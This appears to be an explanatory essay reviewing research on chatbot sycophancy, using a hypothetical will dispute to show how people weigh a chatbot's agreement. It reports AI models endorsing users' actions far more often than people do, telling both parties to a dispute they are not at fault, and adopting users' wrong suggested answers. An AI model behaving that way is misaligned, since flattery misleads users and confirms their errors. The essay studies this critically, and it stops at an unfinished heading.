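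The human answers endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time. Based on the counts in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the 11 models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged about 87. The article's "48% higher" therefore means 48 percentage points, though it could be read as a rate about one and a half times as large. The models endorsed people's actions more than twice as often as the human advisers did.

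These rates leave out answers that took no explicit position, which made up 57 to 86 per cent of the models' answers and 68 per cent of the human ones. Across all answers, humans explicitly endorsed the action in about 12 per cent of cases and the models in 11 to 40 per cent, with two of the smaller models no more approving than people. The difference in disapproval is more consistent. Human advisers told the person they were wrong in about 19 per cent of all answers, and no model did so in more than about 7 per cent. Because the models disapproved so rarely, their agreement is weaker evidence.

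The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of them. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts this way, so any disagreement with the forum counts against the model, even where the forum was too harsh. The third set held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having posted documents. Among the replies that took a position, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 22 per cent for a small Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

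Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which have since been replaced. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four later models in April and May 2026, using a method that depends less on the forum being right. They took 1,000 disputes in which the forum had cleared the writer, paired each with a version told by the other party, and asked the model whether the narrator was at fault. They then counted how often it cleared both narrators. They also compared the consumer apps with the API, which developers use to connect to a model and researchers use for most of their tests.

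| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

In three of the four cases, the public would encounter more of this behaviour than an API test suggests. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the apps was responsible. They also measured softer behaviours, such as validating feelings and accepting the user's framing, but their automated judge agreed poorly with human readers on these, so the result of the two-sided test is more reliable.

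A model can sometimes clear both sides without contradicting itself. Sometimes nobody is at fault, and the model could only answer that the narrator was or wasn't. The two accounts also differ. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night" with colleagues. A fair-minded stranger who heard only one side might sympathise with whoever told it. Some of what the table records may therefore come from hearing only one account. Either way, the man and his sister could each show the other a verdict in their own favour.

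Evidence on the newest models is thinner. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models, including those behind the main chat products in September 2026, and found that every one offered more considerations for the user's position than against it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's own automated audit and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower means less sycophantic. Such scores can show whether a model flatters more than its predecessor, but they don't compare either model's answers with what people would have said.

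### Stating a belief instead of asking a question

The man could type "Did my sister pressure our mother?" or "I'm convinced my sister pressured our mother." The facts are the same either way, so a reply that reflected what people collectively know would be the same too.

*Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, tested whether the phrasing of a prompt changes how sycophantic a chatbot is. The researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether they used "I" or "the user", and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two other models graded the responses. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders'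 scale, according to AISI. The models agreed more with "I am convinced" than with "I believe", and more with "I believe" than with either a plain statement or "the user believes". Hobbies and relationships produced slightly more sycophancy than medical topics.

The effect suggests a simple remedy, turning the user's statement into a question before answering it. Dubois and colleagues tested this with a separate model that rewrote the message and passed on only the question, and with a single model that rewrote the message and then answered it. Both methods reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and using a separate model worked better. That instruction can even backfire, as *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports from tests of six models on questions with a built-in assumption.

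The study used single, artificial messages, and the choice of grader affected the scores far more than the topic did. The remedy is also limited in a quarrel. Rewriting can remove the man's "I'm convinced", but if he has just written six paragraphs about his sister's behaviour, the chatbot still gets his whole side of the story along with the question.

The same weakness appears on questions with a definite right answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 open models, with and without a user's opinion. Every model did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28 per cent. Claiming to be an expert made little difference. This suggests the models were not weighing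 the opinion as evidence, because an expert's view should then have counted for more than a novice's, and "we" for about as much as "I".

### What the chatbot knows about the user

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users or search past conversations. This could improve their advice, since a chatbot could take into account the man's earlier rows with his sister. It could also help the chatbot guess which answer he would like.

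Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between person and claim. The increase shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message.

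Studies using other methods found similar results. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that stored profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45 per cent rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models very often endorsed beliefs recorded in a user's stored memories, but did so much less often when the researchers switched memory off.

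*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports more mixed effects. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models descriptions of users with randomly chosen ages, jobs and personality traits. The models became more emotionally validating in every setting. But when asked for personal advice, they were more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem, and when judging disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. In debates, where the model played an equal with a position to defend, personal details made it give way more easily. The studies may differ because Kelley and Riedl's descriptions didn't indicate which answer the user wanted, while a profile matched to a belief gives a strong hint. If so, a chatbot would be more likely to side with the man if it remembered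 his grudge than if it knew only his age and job.

Personalisation doesn't necessarily make people think more highly of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot had information about them.

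### How many voices is a chatbot worth?

Even if a chatbot passed on what its many human sources thought, without flattery, the number of sources would be a poor guide to how reliable its answer is, because people read the same books, repeat one another and make the same mistakes.

Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. Imagine n people who each estimate some quantity. Their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the group's average is:

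σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With m independent people it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

effective number of voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred people whose errors are unrelated count as a hundred independent opinions, but if their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they count as only 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. Adding more people barely helps, because the number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is two in this case, even with a million people.

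The man's friend gives him one opinion. If 50 strangers on the forum answer him, they bring different experiences, but all rely on his post. If their answers have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about three independent readers. Fifty replies from one model count as barely more than one, since the model tends to repeat itself. These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for family disputes.

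By the same formula, a second opinion adds more when its errors are less correlated with those of the first. If two chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they count as about 1.1 independent voices. A chatbot and a friend with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 1.7, provided they are about equally accurate. The formula overstates the value of groups whose members all lean the same way, because it is based on the assumption that errors scatter around the truth. Averaging more replies does not remove a shared lean towards the person asking, so the 102 models that all favoured the user's side would make a poor panel of judges.

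Counting a model as a single voice doesn't measure the quality of its advice. A model trained on thousands of accounts of contested wills may draw on far more information about them than a friend can. But a friend with bad judgement misleads only a handful of people, and other people's friends make different mistakes, while a model consulted by millions repeats the same bias in every conversation. If both parties to 100 quarrels asked the ChatGPT app that Klem and Peters tested, and it behaved as it did in their test, it would tell both parties they were not at fault in about 45 of them.

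### When is it reasonable to defer?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a demanding account of deference in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her view, I am justified in taking someone's belief on authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Their belief then replaces my own reasons instead of being added to them. She adapts this idea, known as preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

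A simple case shows the appeal of preemption, which means setting aside your own reasons and deferring to an authority. Suppose a doctor identifies 90 per cent of rashes correctly and a patient 60 per cent. If the patient overrules the doctor whenever they disagree, he will be right 60 per cent of the time. He can beat 90 per cent only by spotting cases where the doctor is wrong, and he is probably bad at that. Jennifer Lackey, one of the main critics of preemption, objects that someone who has set aside all their own reasons has no basis for noticing when an authority is badly wrong or is exploiting them.

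Zagzebski had people in mind, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot believes anything. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system could be an epistemic authority without having beliefs or intentions. He considers it too narrow to picture an authority only as an expert who holds a belief and means to pass it on to a layperson, which an AI system may be unable to do. If Hauswald is right, what matters for the man is whether the chatbot is better placed than he is on the particular point he asks about.

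A chatbot's agreement probably does reflect what people collectively know about much of inheritance law, and he can check its answer against statutes and published guides. He should still word his question neutrally, given what Seo and colleagues found about suggested answers.

By contrast, the chatbot has only his account of what happened in his mother's house. There is still a reasonable case for deferring to it, because he is grieving and angry, and a calm outsider might draw better conclusions from the same facts. People consult friends and mediators for this reason. But this justifies deferring only if the outsider's judgement doesn't depend on who is asking, and the consumer apps fell well short of that in the two-sided test. The case is also stronger when the outsider disagrees with him. If the chatbot agrees based only on his account, he ends up where he started if he adopts its verdict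 in place of his own reasons, and he counts the same story twice if he treats the verdict as an additional reason.

A single reply often mixes the two kinds of question. In "Courts look at whether the person was isolated, and your sister cut your mother off from the family," the first half is a point of law that the man could confirm in an afternoon. The second half is his own accusation, and the chatbot could add to that only if he also gave it the solicitor's notes or his sister's account of that year.

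## Why do people see machines as knowledgeable and impartial, and when do they stop checking?

The man in the will dispute can't inspect what a chatbot knows or how fair it is, so he has to guess from signs such as how it writes and what he has heard about AI. Psychologists study such guesses as source credibility, which is how believable an audience finds a speaker. In their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided credibility into expertness (whether the source is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the source is willing to tell it).

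In the best-known experiment on the subject, from 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave university students articles on four topics, including whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription and whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. They attributed the same text to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. For example, some believed that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Straight after reading, the share of students who had moved towards an article's position, minus the share who had moved away from it, was about 23 per cent for the trusted sources and 7 per cent for the distrusted ones. Students remembered the facts equally well whichever source was named.

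Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Students who had read a distrusted source had moved towards its view, apparently because they remembered the claim but no longer connected it with who had made it. Later researchers found that this "sleeper effect" appears only under certain conditions. If it extends to chatbots, the man could dismiss the verdict when he reads it and half believe it a month later.

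Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such research in 2004 and found that credible sources usually persuade more. One exception concerns people who already favour the message. In a 1978 study by Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt, people who already supported a consumer-protection bill became more supportive after hearing from a moderately credible advocate than from a highly credible one. The usual explanation is that supporters supply more arguments of their own when the advocate for their side is less credible. If agreement from a chatbot works the same way, a moderately credible friend could strengthen the man's belief more than a machine he reveres, which is the reverse of the multiplier hypothesis. A study of a consumer bill is weak evidence about family quarrels, but it suggests that findings about messages people did not yet accept may not apply to messages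 that tell them what they already think.

People also give arguments more weight when the outcome could affect them. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students about a proposed new exam. When the exam would arrive too late to affect them, students were swayed mainly by the expertise of whoever proposed it. When they might have to sit it themselves, the quality of the arguments counted for more. The man has a lot at stake, so he may weigh the chatbot's reasons more than its reputation. That would protect him if the reasons were independent of him, but the chatbot bases them on his own account, so he is likely to find them good.

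### The machine heuristic

In 2008, S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State University, proposed that people use a mental shortcut he called the machine heuristic. They assume, roughly, that whatever a machine produces is accurate, objective and free of personal bias. Anything that reminds people they are dealing with a machine can trigger this assumption. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea in 2019 on 160 people who used a chat service to book travel. Those who believed strongly in the heuristic were more willing to give their credit card number to a machine agent than to a human one. Labelling the agent a machine had little effect on people who didn't already hold the belief, so even this study, the best evidence that users trust machines, doesn't show that users in general do.

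People have an obvious reason to see a chatbot as impartial, since it has no personal stake in their disputes. Human sources often do take sides, and Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* points out that polarisation has extended distrust of partisans to experts, which raises the question of whether people who dismiss both would listen to an AI. People also seem to read less intent into a machine. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes an experiment in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can cooperate or betray the other, against an AI agent. Participants became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent, but their cooperation stayed steady with a robotic one, as if they saw no sense in holding a grudge against it.

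But having no stake in a dispute doesn't make a chatbot unbiased. It can have no stake in who gets the house and still favour whoever is typing, as the two-sided tests described earlier found. Someone checking for bias would naturally look for a motive and find none.

The cleanest evidence that people see machines as knowledgeable comes from *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026). Participants looked at pairs of noisy images and tried to spot which one contained a faint striped patch. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed in each choice. The agent was described sometimes as another person and sometimes as a robot. The same formulas generated the accuracy and speed of both, so only the description differed, but participants rated the robot as more confident.

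Colombatto and Fleming repeated this with a "computer algorithm" in place of the robot and general-knowledge questions in place of striped patches, and still found the illusion. It was weaker when the task was to judge which emotion a person was showing. In a last experiment, they changed what participants believed about each agent's ability, and the attributed confidence changed too, so prior belief is a cause of the illusion. The seven experiments were small, with 52 to 113 people in each, and none used a chatbot that talks. Still, they suggest why an unhedged "yes" from a machine could sound more confident than the same "yes" from a person.

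The emotion result fits a broader pattern. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, found that people seek and use advice more when they think the adviser is competent, whether human or AI. But they judge competence task by task. In one experiment the review cites, participants preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion in a photograph and an AI for doing sums. The review also found that people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI more than against a human. Both findings ought to limit a chatbot's authority over a family quarrel, which is more like naming an emotion than doing sums. But if the chatbot wrongly supports a contested personal belief, the man may never learn of the mistake, and so won't hold it against the chatbot.

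The 2024 review mostly covers older systems, including robo-advisers and diagnostic aids, that didn't talk with people about their feelings. It also warns that rapid technical change may make some of the findings outdated.

### Authority without evidence

People can also grant a machine authority without having seen it do anything well. Shivani Kapania and colleagues studied this in India in 2022 through 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people. Their paper, "Because AI is 100% right and safe", takes its title from a participant's words. About 79 per cent of those surveyed were willing to accept decisions made by AI. The researchers use the term "AI authority" for a legitimised power to influence what people do, without adequate evidence of what the system can do. They saw it in people's faith in the system, forgiveness when it failed, self-blame for its errors, and gratitude.

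Self-blame keeps people from losing trust in a bad source as they ordinarily would. Someone who thinks "I must have explained it badly" doesn't treat the machine's mistake as evidence that it is unreliable. People easily think this if they have heard that a chatbot is only as good as the prompt.

Elsewhere people are warier. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and trust was markedly higher in emerging economies than in rich ones. People had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, so they can see a machine as expert without seeing it as trustworthy, as they do with other people. According to Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, women and older people tend to be more mistrustful.

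But stated mistrust is a poor guide to behaviour. In Gillespie's survey, two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. People may distrust AI as a force in society but trust the assistant on their phone. None of these questions asked about advice on a quarrel, but a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, comes closer. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that, in this survey, conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs, and respondents said they would like more challenge and correction. The figure doesn't show whether chatbots rarely disagree with users or users rarely listen when they do.

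### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The Georgia Tech article defines it as a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans, but that belief is the machine heuristic. Automation bias is a behavior, and people can fall into it just because they are busy, even if they don't think highly of machines.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the idea through flight simulator studies in the 1990s and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm.

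In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simplified flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The researchers told the students, correctly, that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

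Professionals did no better. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave 25 airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments did not support. Every pilot in the analysis shut the engine down, though many had said beforehand that a warning message alone would not be enough reason to do so. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never been there.

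Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and traced the errors mainly to attention. People make more of them when handling several tasks at once. Both experts and novices make them, and neither practice nor instruction reliably removes them. Some people look at the right gauge but don't take in what it shows.

Studies of newer AI find the same behaviour. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with an AI's help. They followed its mistaken advice and kept making the same mistakes when they later worked without it. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who were trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with access to a chatbot's suggestions. Doctors whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in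 half the cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for those whose suggestions contained none.

### Agreement gives people nothing to check

In all of these experiments, a machine's error leads people to give a different answer than they otherwise would have, and researchers detect the machine's effect from that change. When the machine agrees with people, there is no such change to detect, which is also why weight on advice can't measure agreement.

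Agreement may also give people less reason to check. A recommendation that contradicts the gauges or the user's own opinion creates a conflict that might make someone look again, while agreement creates no such conflict. Matute told Axios that people need knowledge of how AI works, time to oppose its advice, and "the motivation to do it". A user whose chatbot agrees with him can lack that motivation even if he has the knowledge and time.

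The closest parallel in the simulator studies is therefore the error of omission. When the aid raised no alarm, the students took this as a sign that all was well. The man can likewise take the absence of an objection as a sign that his story has no holes. This is only an analogy, since the aid's job was to raise alarms, as the students knew, while a chatbot may never have checked his story for any holes, though he could easily suppose that it had.

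In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared how people respond to an AI's agreement and disagreement. The 81 participants read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken AI recommendation and answered again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, and the AI agreed with each participant four times and disagreed four times, regardless of which diagnoses the participant chose.

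| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to final answer | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

When the AI agreed with participants, their confidence rose by almost a point, although its agreement carried no information. When it disagreed, they switched diagnosis in nearly half of the cases, yet their average confidence barely fell. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the switching to automation bias, and the uneven change in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes.

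That second inference is weaker than it seems. Participants rated their confidence in whichever diagnosis they ended up with, so even an unbiased person could become more confident after agreement and no less confident after disagreement. Suppose she gives her own diagnosis a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent each, and thinks the AI picks the right diagnosis 60 per cent of the time and each wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 75 per cent by Bayes' rule. If it picks one of the others, the probability of her own diagnosis falls to 33 per cent and that of the AI's choice rises from 25 to 50 per cent. She then switches to the AI's diagnosis and is as confident in it as she was in her original one.

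The participants who kept their diagnosis against the AI's advice provide a better test. They lost only 0.36 points, much less than people gained from agreement. That could be confirmation bias, or these participants may have trusted the AI least from the start. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not measure how much each person trusted it, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

The speed of the answers is also ambiguous. People took less than half as long after the machine agreed with them, but they had nothing to look up and usually only had to click the same option again. The experiment does show that a machine's empty agreement makes people more confident within seconds. The participants were mostly under 35, many came from the researchers' own circles, and they were judging somebody else's symptoms. Someone judging his own sister might hold more firmly to his first answer, or already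 be so sure that agreement would add little.

The same experiment delivered half of the AI's recommendations in a warm, human-sounding voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat mechanical one. Participants rated the human-sounding voice as more trustworthy but no more competent, and its agreement had almost the same effect on their confidence as the mechanical voice's. The estimated difference was 0.05 points, and a difference of more than about a third of a point was unlikely. However, participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so the contrast between them may have been too small to have an effect.

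An AI's agreement can reassure experts too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe earlier work by their co-author Rosbach on pathologists who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, which Rosbach's team called false confirmation. Unexpectedly, time pressure weakened this effect.

### Who checks, and what warmth changes

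Whether people check a chatbot's answer may depend more on who they are than on the answer it gives. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

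Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Almost nothing about the question or answer predicted whether people checked, and they were just as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask follow-up questions of the chatbot that had given them the answer. They were also more likely to be right when the chatbot was right and wrong when it was wrong.

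Yazan and colleagues treat this as the effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who had just accepted six answers without looking any of them up might well report trusting chatbots, so whether people checked could have affected their trust rating. Version B of the multiplier hypothesis has the same timing problem.

Half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The odds of going along with the warm chatbot were about twice as high when its answer was wrong (p = .030) and about 1.9 times as high when it was right (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues stress that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the two estimates are so close that the simpler reading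 is that warmth nudged people towards the chatbot's answer whether or not it was right. A student thesis by Oleksa found that warmth had no such effect on how much weight people gave a chatbot's advice in moral dilemmas, but its 108 participants didn't notice much difference between the chatbots, so it was a weak test. Participants in that study who had low initial confidence did follow the advice more.

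Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer about it. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that circulate widely, such as the mosquito, which kills more people than any other animal but doesn't eat them. The chatbot may therefore have confirmed what these participants already believed. The study didn't record participants' own answers before showing them the chatbot's, so this is a guess, but it is what one would expect if people stop checking when a chatbot agrees with them.

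To find out whether people check less when a chatbot agrees with them, a researcher would have to record their opinions first, then count how often they look things up after agreement and after disagreement. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the method for such a study. It reports an experiment with 304 people that measured separately whether they changed sides and how much the strength of their conviction changed. Agreement can hardly make someone change sides, so a study that counts only those changes would miss any effect agreement has on conviction.

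### When the machine disagrees

The evidence is divided on whether people give a chatbot's disagreement a fair hearing, even if they check less when it agrees. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* reports three experiments by Silvia Dello Russo and a researcher at the French business school. When events were going as people expected, they tended to dismiss an AI that contradicted them, often assuming that it was malfunctioning. When events were unexpected, they responded differently and stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. The man is in the first situation, because a grown-up child moving in and the will changing both fit what he expects.

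Whether people accept a machine's judgment also depends on what it claims. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were honest after seeing an AI's assessment. With a low-accuracy model, they departed much further from the AI's judgment when it called a statement deceptive than when it called one truthful, and they resisted the accusations more as the AI's stated confidence rose. People seem to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, but they may not do the same for a sister they already blame.

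Other studies show that disagreement does influence people. Röthlingshöfer's participants gave up their own diagnosis almost half the time. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people judged matters such as income and reoffending, then saw the opinions of several AIs. Their confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points when the panel was unanimous and fell by about 0.2, roughly half as much, when it was divided.

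An AI that disagrees with someone in conversation may be more persuasive than a person would be. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change a machine's, so they see less reason to argue with it. Arguing also strengthens people's belief in their own position. Participants argued more when told that the AI could be persuaded, and its advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when the AI sent a message that participants couldn't reply to.

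These results are less contradictory than they seem. Röthlingshöfer's participants had no training, no stake in the fictional patient, and nothing to lose by switching. People can also dismiss a contradicting AI as broken more easily when it only makes a recommendation than when it gives reasons over several turns. The stake may be the most important difference. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports a Penn State study in which patients took an AI's disagreement seriously when it undermined someone else's judgement. In the study, 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then consulted an AI system for a second opinion. Patients found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed.

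No study here tests what people do when a chatbot disputes their own account of a family quarrel. But suppose the man behaves like the people in the IÉSEG experiments and grants a chatbot authority only when it agrees. He is undecided and asks three chatbots, whose replies we generously assume are independent. Two agree with him and one disagrees. Using the likelihood ratios from earlier, he multiplies his odds of being right by 3 for each agreement, but he dismisses the disagreement as faulty and leaves his odds unchanged. He ends at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. With the true ratios of 1.125 for agreement and 0.5 for disagreement, he should have ended at about 39 per cent, because the reply he dismissed was stronger evidence than the two agreements combined.

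People seem to reward agreement with trust. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred models that took their side. But chatbots can also earn trust in other ways. Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that people with strong conspiracy beliefs, who might be expected to want confirmation, responded well to a news chatbot that gave balanced views.

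### Agreement without compliments

Whether people trust a chatbot's agreement seems to depend partly on whether it looks like flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. Every chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. An adaptive chatbot then argued only for the participant's side, while a consistent one kept presenting both sides. Each came in a complimentary version, full of phrases like "That's an excellent point!", and a neutral version that avoided praise and emotion.

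Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. Sun and Wang also counted how many participants who started with a positive or negative view of self-driving cars kept or strengthened that view afterwards.

| Chatbot | Authenticity | Kept or strengthened their view | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, with compliments | 3.55 | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| Agreed, neutral tone | 4.09 | 72.9% | 0.40 |
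| Gave both sides, with compliments | 4.03 | 60.4% | 0.45 |
| Gave both sides, neutral tone | 3.71 | 57.1% | 0.45 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral and less authentic when it was complimentary. Of the people who received compliments along with agreement, 26 wrote sceptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A 26-year-old whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone noticed that it kept agreeing with him, but he took this sycophancy as evidence in his favour: "I think I was making good points".

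Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust when it comes without compliments and lowers it when it comes with them, but their evidence is indirect. The effect of agreement on how authentic the chatbot seemed depended on whether it gave compliments, and people who found it more authentic also trusted it more. The link between authenticity and trust is a statistical association between ratings from the same questionnaire, and it only just reached significance for cognitive trust, meaning how reliable, informed and expert participants thought the chatbot was. Going by the published standard errors, the data support a difference between the two tones, but do not clearly show that agreement raised authenticity without compliments or lowered it with them. Compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which went with more trust, so they may have both raised and lowered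 trust.

The two chatbots also differed little in tone. Participants rated the complimentary one 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81, possibly because people find even a neutral chatbot friendly. Stronger flattery might have put participants off more.

The experiment provides even weaker evidence about beliefs. Attitudes to self-driving cars didn't shift significantly overall. More people kept or strengthened their view with the agreeing chatbot than with the balanced ones, but the average change was no larger, and Sun and Wang don't report a statistical test of either comparison. They chose the topic because opinion on it was evenly divided, but few people worry much about self-driving cars.

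The result still matters to anyone trying to make chatbots less sycophantic, because praise is what users notice and complain about. If a developer removes the compliments but leaves the agreement, the man still reads, now in the measured tone of a solicitor's letter, that the circumstances are consistent with undue pressure. The line about him always having been a good judge of people is gone, and it was the one cue that might have made him suspicious.

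## Do people give a chatbot's word more weight than a friend's, a crowd's or an expert's?

The man's friend could send him the same measured sentence about undue pressure that the chatbot just gave him. To test whether advice sways people more when it comes from a machine, psychologists often use the judge-adviser experiment, the before-and-after design used to measure weight on advice. The participant is the judge, and the method goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in the 1980s. Researchers vary who the adviser is, or who the participant thinks it is, and compare the weight on advice in each group.

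Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate what percentage of each Japanese news article a person had written. Some articles were written by people, some by an AI and some partly by each. If a student answers 40, sees that ChatGPT's answer is 80, and settles on 64, the student has moved 24 of the 40 points towards ChatGPT's answer, so the weight given to the advice is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6.

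A high weight can be justified. If the student's own answers are about as accurate as the adviser's, moving halfway to the adviser's answer, a weight of 0.5, works best on average. People usually move much less than that, according to a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues that Fu and Hanaki cite. So if people give a machine more weight than a person, they may be trusting the machine too much or the person too little.

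### Before chatbots

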